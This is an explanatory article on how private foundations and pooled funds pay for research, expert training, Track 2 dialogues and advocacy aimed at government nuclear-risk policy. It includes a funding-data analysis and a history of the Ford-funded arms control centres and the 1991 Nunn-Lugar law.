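# Philanthropic funding of government-facing work on nuclear and other catastrophic risks

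## Who pays for outside work on catastrophic risk and why

Governments make most of the decisions about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other catastrophic risks (risks of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more). A small community of researchers, former officials and campaigners outside government tries to influence those decisions, and private donors pay for much of its work. They fund studies, training for specialists, meetings between experts from rival states, and campaigns aimed at legislators. All of this work is government-facing because the donors hope it will change what a government does.

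Philanthropists have funded policy work on nuclear risk for longer than on any other catastrophic risk. The largest private funder in the field is Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation established by Andrew Carnegie. It has made over 620 nuclear grants since 1983, worth about $180 million, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

Much of the work concerns arms control or nonproliferation. Arms control is agreement between states that already have weapons to cap them, cut them or allow the other side to inspect them. Nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and from states beyond the nine that now have them. Its main legal instrument is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which members meet to review every five years. Many nonproliferation projects deal with weapons-usable material, meaning highly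 enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A nuclear bomb requires one or the other, so locking up or destroying the material helps even when no one knows who might want it.

New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the NPT review conference that year ended without an agreed document. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) point out that the world's arsenals have no enforceable limits for the first time since the 1970s, and that China is projected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

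### Funders, grantees and officials

Carnegie is a private foundation, a US charity that is usually funded by one donor, family or company and mostly makes grants. Private foundations may not pay for lobbying. The MacArthur Foundation, also a private foundation, made roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020, according to its *Why We Support This Work*, and then left the field. A public charity draws on a broad base of supporters and may lobby within limits. Ploughshares is a public charity that raises money from individuals and passes it on as grants. It began in 1981 in the San Francisco living room of the sculptor Sally Lilienthal, according to its *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026).

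Individual donors who do not want to choose grants themselves can give to a pooled fund, where one team makes grants with many donors' money. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs one for global catastrophic risks, and Longview Philanthropy runs one for nuclear weapons policy. In 2025 both organizations joined Carnegie Corporation of New York and others in a funders' consortium with up to $10.2 million in funding (Carnegie, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2025).

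Carnegie's January 2026 grants give a fair idea of who receives the money. Princeton University got $800,000 for technical research and training, and Harvard got $600,000 for research on deterrence and nonproliferation. The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship, which prepares young people for careers in security policy, got $320,000. ReThink Media got $500,000 for communications work. Several recipients are think tanks, research organisations that write more for policymakers than for scholars. Some think tanks also take government money. *Meet our Funders*, from the British think tank BASIC, lists Canada's defence department and the Dutch, Norwegian and Swedish foreign ministries alongside charitable trusts.

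All these groups want to reach the few people who shape nuclear policy, whom Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes as "a small circle of decision-makers and the people who advise them". In Washington, the circle includes officials in the White House and the defence and state departments, plus the members of Congress who follow the subject and their staff. When the Trump administration finalised a nuclear cooperation deal with Saudi Arabia in July 2026, the Arms Control Association, a membership and research group, sent a memo to every congressional office within 24 hours. Congress would have 90 session days to block or amend the deal, according to the association's message to supporters, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Other groups recruit former officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and two research centres formed a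 task force of former senior officials from both parties to draft a US strategy against proliferation, according to the *2025 NTI Annual Impact Report* (2026).

### One grant, from application to briefing

In June 2025 the consortium invited proposals for projects costing $50,000 to $750,000 and lasting up to two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) required a concept note of no more than 1,000 words that named the problem, the audience, the budget, and the expected "material impact on nuclear risk." Under the rules, every consortium member assessed every note. Successful applicants then wrote a longer proposal, which outside experts reviewed.

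Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded a grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, for a twelve-month project to find ways of checking whether satellites carry nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but gives them no means of checking one another's satellites, and a state that suspects cheating may be tempted to move first. The Council proposed a series of meetings at which verification experts, diplomats, scientists and satellite companies would work on the problem and then write recommendations for policymakers at the UN and in national governments. The foundation's grant record, *Council on Strategic Risks*, dates the award to 11 December 2025.

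The consortium funded twelve of nearly 500 applications in its first round, for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The Council's share was $487,000. Carnegie contributed $350,000 of that, and Longview and at least one other funder contributed the rest. Each funder writes its own contract and sets its own rule on overheads (15 percent at Carnegie, 10 percent at Longview with some exceptions), so a joint grant still requires several sets of paperwork.

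Donors may also have to pay to get recommendations in front of government officials. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes a $50,000 grant for this step. The Brookings Institution and the Hoover Institution, two large think tanks, had been running talks between American and Chinese experts on the dangers of advanced AI. The grant let them hold joint roundtables and briefings for administration officials on what the talks had produced. Founders Pledge reports that more policymakers, and a wider range of them, could now benefit from the talks, but it does not report any decision that followed.

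In October 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded the Arms Control Association $500,000 for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations, one of seven awards listed in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). In September 2026, the association held a public event on the same subject at the National Press Club in Washington with retired Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan suggested that the coming Trump-Xi meeting might turn the 2024 US-China agreement on human control of nuclear use into concrete measures (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

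Private donors fund government-facing work in five main ways, and the Council's grant combines two of them, research and unofficial talks. Research can give officials a detailed proposal. Carnegie paid for a team at Princeton that suggested a new core for Iran's Arak reactor that could not make weapons-grade material. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), Iran then proposed cutting plutonium production, which removed a technical obstacle to the 2015 nuclear deal. Unofficial talks bring together people from rival states who hold no office (Track 2), sometimes with officials attending in a private capacity (Track 1.5). Donors also train experts who later advise governments or join them. They pay for advocacy too. In 2010 Ploughshares helped organise the campaign for Senate approval of New START. Occasionally donors fund work inside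 an official programme. Founders Pledge gave the Institute for Progress, a think tank, $150,000 for a government placement in AI and biosecurity.

### How much money there is

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding of nuclear issues at about $47 million a year and US government spending at $63.4 billion, or roughly $1,350 for every private dollar. But the two figures cover different kinds of work. The government figure, which Toma takes from the Congressional Budget Office, is the cost of nuclear forces, while private money mostly pays people who want to limit or steer those forces. Governments also pay for diplomats, inspectors and guards for nuclear material. Private funding would still be far below that spending, but the gap would be much smaller.

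The $47 million comes from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants that the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors, keeps with Candid, which collects data on nonprofits. Toma was the association's executive director. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, reproduces the Map's yearly totals, ending with 2021:

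| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

The average of these six years is $52 million, close to Toma's figure, but the highest year is three times the lowest. Donors changing their minds does not explain all of that variation.

 

Some of the change in yearly totals comes from how grants are recorded. Foundations date a grant by the day they award it, even if the money is meant to last for years. Carnegie's earlier grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, for example, is dated September 2020 and ran for 20 months. A tally by award date puts all of it in 2020, although the Council was still spending it in 2022. With so few large funders, one or two big multi-year awards can raise one year's total and make the next year's look low. Each funder's share can swing in the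 same way. MacArthur supplied about $15 million of Toma's $47 million, or a third, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its share of the 2021 money at nearly 60 percent.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. The same article reported that nuclear issues got less than 1 percent of peace and security funding in 2021. If nuclear work received $27.2 million, the whole field must have received more than $2.7 billion. But Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index*, which counts only foundations and public charities, put the field at 1.2 percent of nearly $33 billion in foundation giving, or about $400 million. The gap probably exists because the Map also includes US government grants. GiveWell's older *Nuclear security* estimated nuclear security funding at about $30 million a year, but counted only several major US foundations.

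Forecasts made from the same data differ too. Toma expected private funding to settle at $42 million after MacArthur's exit, because Longview planned to give about $10 million a year. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* forecast about $30 million, roughly the earlier total minus MacArthur's funding, with no new funders.

Updating the series from press releases also risks counting money twice. On 29 January 2026, Carnegie announced $8.2 million in grants and the consortium announced $5.44 million. Eight of Carnegie's grants, worth just under $3 million, were its contributions to consortium projects, so the two announcements together came to about $10.7 million, not $13.6 million. Pooled funds add another difficulty because the amounts they receive and grant in a year can differ widely. Founders Pledge's fund took in $8.25 million in 2025 and granted only $1.68 million. An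 estimate of "tens of millions of dollars a year" is about as precise as the data allow.

### The case for private money, and the doubt

A government that spends $63 billion a year on nuclear forces can afford its own analysts. The usual argument for private money is that those analysts, unlike outsiders, cannot easily question the policy they serve. Toma argues that governments pursue narrow national interests and need a check. James Scouras agrees, and his years in government give his view some weight. He is a former chief scientist of an office in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. In a review printed with *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), he wrote that philanthropy can challenge "unimaginative, even wrongheaded and dangerous, government policies".

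Donors can also pay for talks with adversaries when officials cannot hold their own. Founders Pledge gave the Pacific Forum, a research institute, $250,000 to start a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts because it reasoned that governments need such conversations but struggle to begin them. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists together give $1 million to $4 million a year to back-channel talks involving the United States, a small sum even for this field.

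Speed is a third advantage, at least in theory. Policy windows, the short periods in which a government will consider a proposal it would otherwise ignore, can close before a grant cycle ends. During the Iran negotiations of 2015, foundations paid for back-channel talks over dinners in Geneva. The consortium's open call was much slower, with six months between the deadline and the announcement of winners. A single funder with uncommitted money can move faster than a competition with two rounds of review. Longview pays for research in advance, so that a proposal is ready when a window opens.

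The evidence that foundations back unpopular ideas is mixed. Founders Pledge gave $400,000 for work on how to end a nuclear war once it has started, a subject many people find distasteful or defeatist. But it says in its own guide that other funders had severely neglected the subject, "possibly for ideological reasons". One explanation Ruhl considers is that funders and think tanks follow government interests, even though private money should free them from having to do so.

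These sums may be too small to matter. By Toma's figures, Lockheed Martin alone spent $12.8 million on lobbying in 2020, more than a quarter of what all private donors gave to nuclear work in a typical year (though Lockheed was lobbying on defence in general). Supporters reply that a grant need not match the arsenal's budget if it can redirect a little of it. That is a fair reply, but it depends on whether grants do change decisions, which are mostly made in secret. Toma concedes that few politicians would admit that a campaign had changed their vote, and that much of the evidence would be correlational. In *Reclaiming Relevance*, Persbo and Seyle (2025) quote Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president at MacArthur, as saying of the end of the Cold War that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact".

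Ruhl also questions whether a grant that did change policy would make nuclear war less likely, because experts disagree about which policies reduce that risk. They disagree, for example, about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable, and there have been too few nuclear wars to test their theories.

Most of the people who make the case for private funding also give the money or receive it. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, a member of the consortium, and Founders Pledge and Longview are asking for donations. Toma's paper came out of a $2,000 grant, which Founders Pledge disclosed in *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*. Their enthusiasm therefore deserves less weight, and their admissions of doubt, which run against their interest, deserve more. The Arak reactor case could persuade a sceptic, because the funder, the researchers, the technical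 idea and the Iranian proposal are all on record. There is no record of what followed the Brookings and Hoover briefings.

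## Funding the training of experts who advise or join governments

Field-building grants support the people and institutions of a subject over many years, in the hope that some future government will need them, whereas most policy grants aim at a particular decision. The donor cannot know in advance which people a government will need or for what problem. A foundation gives a university enough money to open a centre and run it for five years or more. The centre hires a few senior people and takes on fellows, usually graduate students or recent PhDs, who get an income and time to study weapons and treaties. Some fellows later take government jobs, while others stay in universities and think tanks, where officials call them about problems that nobody in the office understands.

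### Who paid for the first experts

The US government paid to train much of the first generation of experts, often in secret. In *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, Evangelista (2025) divides the history into four eras: secret government funding from the Second World War into the 1960s, a "Golden Age" of foundation money in the 1970s and 1980s, a decline after the Cold War, and a revival after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Evangelista teaches at Cornell, relies heavily on its papers, and calls the account idiosyncratic.

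In the first era the CIA and its wartime predecessor worked with universities, especially Princeton and Yale, where the CIA also recruited agents. When Yale's president objected in 1951 to the policy-relevant work of the university's Center of International Studies, the centre moved to Princeton with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The armed forces had their own sources of expertise, such as the RAND Corporation, which began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces project. Academics such as the economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of arms control theory, moved between RAND and their universities.

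Some of the government money was given openly. In the 1960s Harvard's Center for International Affairs had a Defense Department contract to study whether an international agreement could stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and another from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's International Affairs Center New Emphasis*, Schelling said the centre would take money from any agency that met its conditions, which ruled out classified work.

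By the early 1970s this generation was getting old. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that no one would replace it. So did McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, who now ran the Ford Foundation. Harvard legend has it that the two sketched out a set of university arms control centres over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, who assembled the history of the Harvard centre, says only that the story "might even be true".

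In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and international security. Evangelista reports that Harvard received $3 million and Cornell $400,000 over five years, and that MIT and a graduate institute in Geneva also got early grants. In its annual report for 1973, Ford said the purpose was to support scholars and scientists "able to provide expert guidance on arms control issues". Bundy made the programme a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures, so the grants went out quickly.

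Harvard funded 11 fellows in the first year and had 21 research fellows the year after. More than 400 passed through the programme over the next quarter-century. In 1977 Ford gave Harvard another $4 million to turn the programme into a permanent Center for Science and International Affairs at the Kennedy School of Government. According to The Harvard Crimson's *4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*, Doty hoped the centre would train people to deal with international issues in their careers. The centre would also publish a journal, *International Security*. Harvard probably received Ford's earlier $3 million in instalments, since The Harvard Crimson's *A 4 Million Vote of Confidence* describes that support as smaller annual grants.

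Ford also funded Cornell's Peace Studies Program, which the chemist Franklin Long had founded in 1970, before the grant. The programme became better known for critics of the arms race than for officials, while Harvard and Stanford each produced a secretary of defense (Ashton Carter and William Perry). Evangelista suggests that geography contributed, because Ithaca has no train station and Cornell's professors spend less time in Washington. But Harvard also received over seven times more money from Ford than Cornell in 1973, and its professors already knew the people in power, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the grant from that of the connections.

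### Growth in the 1980s and decline in the 1990s

Carnegie Corporation of New York started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, a year after David Hamburg became the foundation's president. US-Soviet tension was high and there was little dialogue. The foundation's *Investments in Nuclear Security* describes a programme meant to fill gaps in what Americans knew about nuclear policy and the Soviet Union, and to revive international security as a field of study. The programme funded arms control work, contacts with Soviet counterparts, and efforts to strengthen American institutions. Carnegie also supported a series of Aspen Institute conferences that brought congressional policymakers together with leading specialists on US-Soviet relations.

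The MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984. Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had been science adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, led the creation of its peace and security programme and recruited Ruth Adams, a longtime editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, to run it. In seven years Adams helped give out $133 million to 655 recipients, or about $200,000 each. A batch of 65 grants in January 1988, worth just over $13 million, included graduate fellowships, undergraduate internships at arms control centres, and $600,000 each for Columbia, Stanford and Berkeley, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). MacArthur defined the field broadly, and its grantees included anthropologists, journalists, activists and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers.

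Specialists also need organisations to work for once a fellowship ends. Andrew Carnegie set up the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, with $10 million in 1910, a year before he founded the Corporation. From the early 1970s the Endowment housed the Arms Control Association, and for fourteen years it paid a substantial part of the Association's running costs.

When the Cold War ended, most of the large foundations lost interest. Ford turned to social justice and education in the United States. MacArthur kept its security programme but broadened it to include migration, refugees and sustainability, and later ended its institutional support for Cornell's programme.

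Ford had tried to protect Cornell against this. In 1978 it offered the Peace Studies Program a $500,000 endowment on condition that the university add $250,000 and pay the programme $30,000 a year, rising over time. Cornell accepted but never made the annual payments. Five years later one of its vice presidents warned in a memo that the university might be "delinquent" on a further promise to raise more endowment money. Evangelista, who has pressed the university on the matter, concludes that a foundation whose interests have changed may be neither able nor willing to enforce an old agreement. Harvard's centre fared better. Its *BCSIA Annual Report, 1996-1997* records a new endowment that year from the Belfer family, after whom the centre is now named.

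### Did the experts change policy?

In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) made the most ambitious claim for experts of this kind, that an American epistemic community developed the idea of nuclear arms control and that the idea then spread to the Soviet Union. An epistemic community is a network of experts with a recognised claim to authority on a subject that matters for policy. Its members may come from several professions, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

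Adler starts from the fact that no two countries had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theory instead of experience. A group of physicists, economists and strategists at RAND, in universities and on presidential advisory committees supplied one. They held that the greatest danger arose when one side could disarm the other by striking first. If both sides could always retaliate, neither would gain by starting a war. It followed that each country should want its enemy's missiles to survive an attack, and that defending cities can make war more likely, because a government that expects to block retaliation may be readier to strike. Most senior American officers found such theories odd. In Adler's account, the US government nonetheless chose them as the basis for negotiation, Soviet counterparts came to share them, and the two governments built them into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic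 Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two missile defence sites.

Adler had research money from Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which Ford had paid for. The dates are a bigger problem for using Adler's argument to defend foundations. Schelling and others had published the theory by 1961, and Nixon signed the treaty in May 1972, ten months before Ford's board voted the money for its centres. The experts Adler describes had trained largely in wartime laboratories, at RAND and on government committees. Ford did fund a joint Harvard-MIT study group on arms control in the early 1960s, so private funders can claim a small share of the credit.

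Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, offers a rival explanation for the treaties, arguing that a shared wish for stability cannot account for them. The 1963 test ban was largely a way to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty suited the two superpowers because both wanted to remain the only ones. Nixon wanted missile defence but had trouble getting it funded. The Senate approved the money by one vote in August 1969, during a public revolt against the Vietnam War. With the Soviet arsenal growing and Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons, Nixon accepted the ABM Treaty as the best deal available.

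Nixon privately shared many of the doubts of the treaty's critics, but he used the arms controllers' language when he told Congress that the agreements reduced "the causes of fear". Meanwhile his administration pressed ahead with missiles that carried several warheads each, which make a first strike more tempting because one missile can destroy several targets. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Cameron has strong evidence for what presidents thought, because his earlier book on the subject draws on declassified conversations between Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon and their closest advisers, according to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2018). Cameron also had foundation support, from MacArthur, so the source of the money does not explain why the two scholars disagree.

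Franklin Long's experience suggests that officials did pick experts who agreed with them. Long had served on Eisenhower's science advisory committee and as an assistant director of the arms control agency before starting the Cornell programme. In the late 1960s he was in line to head the National Science Foundation, until Nixon learned that he opposed missile defence and rejected the nomination.

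Still, Adler and Cameron are closer than they first appear. Adler also says that the government selected the experts' ideas, and a government can only select from ideas that somebody has already worked out. Nixon needed an agreement by 1971 for political reasons, and when he had to win support for it, a developed case for limiting defences was already available. The experts supplied a policy and a vocabulary, and politics determined when Nixon wanted them, so I would not say that the experts changed his mind.

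The American theory's influence on the Soviet Union is harder to judge. The Soviet government pressed for limits on missile defence, which fits Adler's view that the theory had become accepted there. But Soviet negotiators may simply have feared an American system more advanced than their own.

The experts also disagreed about what they had achieved. Adler describes the community as several factions with some common ground, and the grantees' own papers support this. In Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers the year to February 1977, the biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote that the numerical limits from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had at best sped up the race for better weapons. He thought the value of the talks might lie in the discussions themselves, through which each side could learn what the other needed for its security.

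### From funded post to office

Funders often justify this funding by pointing to individuals' careers. Carnegie Corporation of New York counts the New START treaty among the Carnegie Endowment's greatest successes because Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, had directed the Endowment's Moscow centre from 2006 to 2008. She called the centre a "platform to plan the next stages of arms reduction". President Obama made her an assistant secretary of state in 2009, and Carnegie Corporation says that her preparatory work in Moscow "translated directly into policy action".

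The Endowment's post for Gottemoeller in Moscow probably helped the treaty talks, but there would very likely have been a treaty without it. The post let her work on the next treaty while the other party held the White House. She was already an expert, having worked on nuclear weapons in the Clinton administration. Obama's reasons for wanting a treaty and Russia's reasons for signing one did not depend on the post. Without it, she might have been a less well-prepared negotiator, or Obama might have chosen someone else with much the same aims.

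Bonnie Jenkins's case is less well documented. She did research at Harvard with MacArthur support and later became under secretary of state for arms control and international security, the State Department's most senior post in the field. MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* covers this in one sentence and does not say what the research was or whether it contributed to her appointment. Early support could in principle matter more than funding a post for someone already senior, because a young researcher without it may leave the field. Heather Williams, whose doctoral work MacArthur helped fund, says the foundation invested in people who were committed to the field but "didn't see a professional way forward". She now directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and so belongs to the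 larger group of experts who advise governments from outside.

Some people move directly between foundations and government. McGeorge Bundy went from the White House to the Ford Foundation. Nadia Schadlow was a programme officer at the Smith Richardson Foundation, a conservative funder, before she worked at the Pentagon and then in the first Trump administration.

Somebody had a reason to mention each of these people, and a list of successes would look much the same whether or not the grants made a difference. A proper test would compare Harvard's 400 or so fellows with similar applicants the centre turned down, and count how many in each group reached government. The funders' accounts don't include this comparison.

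### What funders pay for now

Training is a fairly small part of what the field's largest private funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, supports today. Of the $8.2 million it announced for twenty organisations in January 2026, about $1 million went to three grants mainly for training. One funds the Scoville fellowship. Another gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, a programme for new professionals meant to close the knowledge gap between nuclear policy and artificial intelligence. The third gives Dartmouth College $300,000 to teach new scholars how to model the effects of nuclear weapons. Counting all of Princeton's grant, only part of which is for training, raises the share from an eighth to a little over a fifth. None of the eight grants made through the funders' consortium has training as its stated purpose.

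The $3 million that Ford gave Harvard in 1973 would be worth more than $20 million now. In real terms, that is more than twice what all twenty of Carnegie's grantees received together.

Fellowships are expensive for the number of people they reach. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* describes an award that paid for about eight fellows a year, senior mentors with policy experience, media training, and research and administrative costs. MacArthur, which has since left the field, had five such grantees in nuclear security education and training. If the other four supported similar numbers of fellows, the foundation was funding perhaps forty people a year.

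### Delay, elections and jobs

A student who takes up a fellowship at 25 is unlikely to hold a senior post for another fifteen or twenty years, and by then the funder may have turned to other work, as Ford had by the 1990s. Gottemoeller went from the Moscow centre to the State Department within about a year, but only because she was already senior. Supporting experienced people while they are out of office can produce results as soon as the next election, but it does not address the ageing of the field. Doty and Bundy set out to solve that problem, and any long gap in funding for students risks bringing it back.

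How much influence funded experts have depends heavily on who wins elections. Gottemoeller and Jenkins both took their arms control posts under Democratic presidents, and Evangelista notes that most of the major foundations in the field have leaned to the liberal left. When a president does not want their advice, funded experts can do little except object. When President Reagan proposed a missile defence system in space, physicists at Cornell and Illinois organised a boycott, and by 1987 more than half of the physicists in the top twenty US departments had pledged not to work on it.

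Libertarian donors have also funded security expertise. Between 2015 and 2019 the foundations of the industrialists Charles and David Koch, who favoured a more restrained foreign policy, spent about $25 million on university centres for international security, including ones at Notre Dame, Texas A&M, Harvard and MIT. The centres cover security in general, not only nuclear weapons. A Koch-funded scholar might get a hearing in an administration that would ignore someone from the Arms Control Association.

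Fellowships also achieve little if fellows cannot find jobs in the field afterwards. In 2002 MacArthur offered to fund university posts for scientists who would work on security policy, provided the universities kept the posts when the funding ended. Many universities used the money for positions they already had, but Cornell created a new one, which still exists. Peace research institutes in European cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt continued through the 1990s, while neither the US federal government nor the states supported anything comparable.

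Federal support, already limited, has shrunk further. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's Minerva programme, which had funded university research on security since 2008, usually with $15 million to $20 million a year. That March it also fired most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 and which had given fellowships to doctoral students.

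## How foundation-funded research fed into the Nunn-Lugar programme

Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, which Ford's grants had started, was studying the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the Soviet Union began to fall apart. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) set out how Moscow might lose control of its weapons. The book came out in November, and that same month Congress passed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy them. Most people call the law Nunn-Lugar, after Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. The programme took the name Cooperative Threat Reduction in 1993.

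Carnegie Corporation of New York helped pay for the book, and its president, David Hamburg, arranged the meeting at which the lead author, Ashton Carter, briefed Senators Nunn and Lugar. Carnegie writes in its own history that the book "in turn led to the development of" the law. But in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), the historian Benjamin Soskis compared the main accounts and concluded that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, though almost certainly not as fast.

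Soskis quotes those accounts at length, and many of them come from people who took part. Nunn and Lugar wrote one, and Carter wrote another with William Perry, who led a research group at Stanford. Richard Combs, an aide to Nunn, and Jane Wales, then a programme officer at Carnegie, also published accounts. Three later studies are by people who did not take part: Scott Kohler's 2007 case study for a casebook on foundations, Sara Kutchesfahani's 2010 doctoral thesis at University College London, and a 2010 case study by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood for the US National Defense University.

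### Grants before the crisis

When the foundations began this work in the 1980s, few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. According to Kohler, MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between December 1984 and December 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. John Steinbruner, who ran foreign policy studies at Brookings, used that grant and money from Carnegie and Brookings's own endowment to develop the idea of cooperative security. Rivals would do more than agree to limits. They would also be open with each other about their nuclear holdings and work together to protect and reduce them.

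Wales says the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which has since closed, also supported the early research. Soskis found that few other sources mention it.

Brookings formed a consortium with Harvard's centre, its counterpart at Stanford, and the Carnegie Endowment. The foundations paid for the Aspen Institute's seminars for members of Congress and for a series of Washington dinners where researchers met politicians and officials. Carter and Perry recall frequently meeting both Nunn and Lugar at events sponsored by Carnegie. *A New Concept of Cooperative Security*, the three lead researchers' joint statement of the theory, appeared in 1992, after the law had passed, so if the Brookings grant influenced Congress, it did so through conversations and earlier papers.

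### The coup and the failed amendment

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest for three days and tried to take over the government. Shortly afterwards, another participant at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest invited Nunn to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviet leadership keep central control of its weapons. Soskis quotes no account of who paid for the Budapest conference. But Carnegie and MacArthur both funded Aspen's congressional seminars, so a foundation may have had a small part in forming Nunn's conviction.

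Others in Washington were already arguing about the weapons. On 13 September, two months before Harvard's book came out, Baker Spring (1991) complained that President Bush and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, were using fears about nuclear control to justify preserving a central authority in Moscow. He was writing in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

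A week after the coup, Les Aspin, the Democratic chair of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. He and Nunn later merged their plans into one amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Bernstein and Wood, the amendment covered humanitarian aid, technical help to transport, store and dismantle nuclear and chemical weapons, converting arms factories to civilian work, environmental clean-up, and training and housing for discharged missile officers.

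The White House gave the amendment little support, and many members of Congress saw it as foreign aid, which was unpopular with voters in 1991. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Robert Dole, the Republican leader, complains about politicians who told voters that "if you live anywhere else but in America, President Bush will help you". Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment around 13 November.

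Meanwhile Soviet officials and analysts were coming to Washington to ask for help. Kutchesfahani lists four visitors between late October and 15 November: Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister for atomic energy; Aleksandr Yakovlev, a senior adviser to Gorbachev; and Andrei Kokoshin and Sergey Rogov, analysts at Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Around 24 October, Mikhailov told a group of senators who followed arms control that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its weapons.

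### From the briefing to the law

On 19 November Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner together with Nunn and Lugar. Carter explained that the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons was weak to begin with and could break down if republics seceded or order collapsed. Weapons, material or knowledge might then reach dangerous hands. The book recommended an American programme to assist whatever governments emerged.

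The meeting was probably in Lugar's office, where Nunn, Lugar and Combs all place it. Carter and Perry put it in Nunn's office, though later in the same book they say the drafting took place in Lugar's.

The senators' aides were already working on a similar plan. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three of them, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Combs, to draft a bill. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators from both parties to a working breakfast, where Carter repeated his briefing. The senators agreed to support the plan, though not all of them did so out of concern about Soviet warheads. Carter and Perry mention some political bargaining, which Nunn swore Carter to keep secret. The next day Nunn and Lugar argued for the plan in the *Washington Post*.

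The Senate adopted their amendment by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, twelve days after the first one had failed. Carter and Perry date the vote to 28 November, Thanksgiving Day, but the Congressional Record confirms the earlier date. All eight opponents were Republicans, but Republican co-sponsors included Dole and Jesse Helms, one of the Senate's fiercest critics of foreign aid. The two chambers agreed on a final text on 27 November, and Bush signed it on 12 December, the same month the Soviet Union dissolved.

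Accounts of the money differ because the Senate passed two measures on the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported the total. Nunn and Lugar recalled $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid, but their own amendment contained only the $500 million. The $200 million was presumably for a separate amendment by senators David Boren and William Cohen to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities on military aircraft. The airlift has its own title in the final act, according to the summary in Voteview's database of congressional votes (*Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*).

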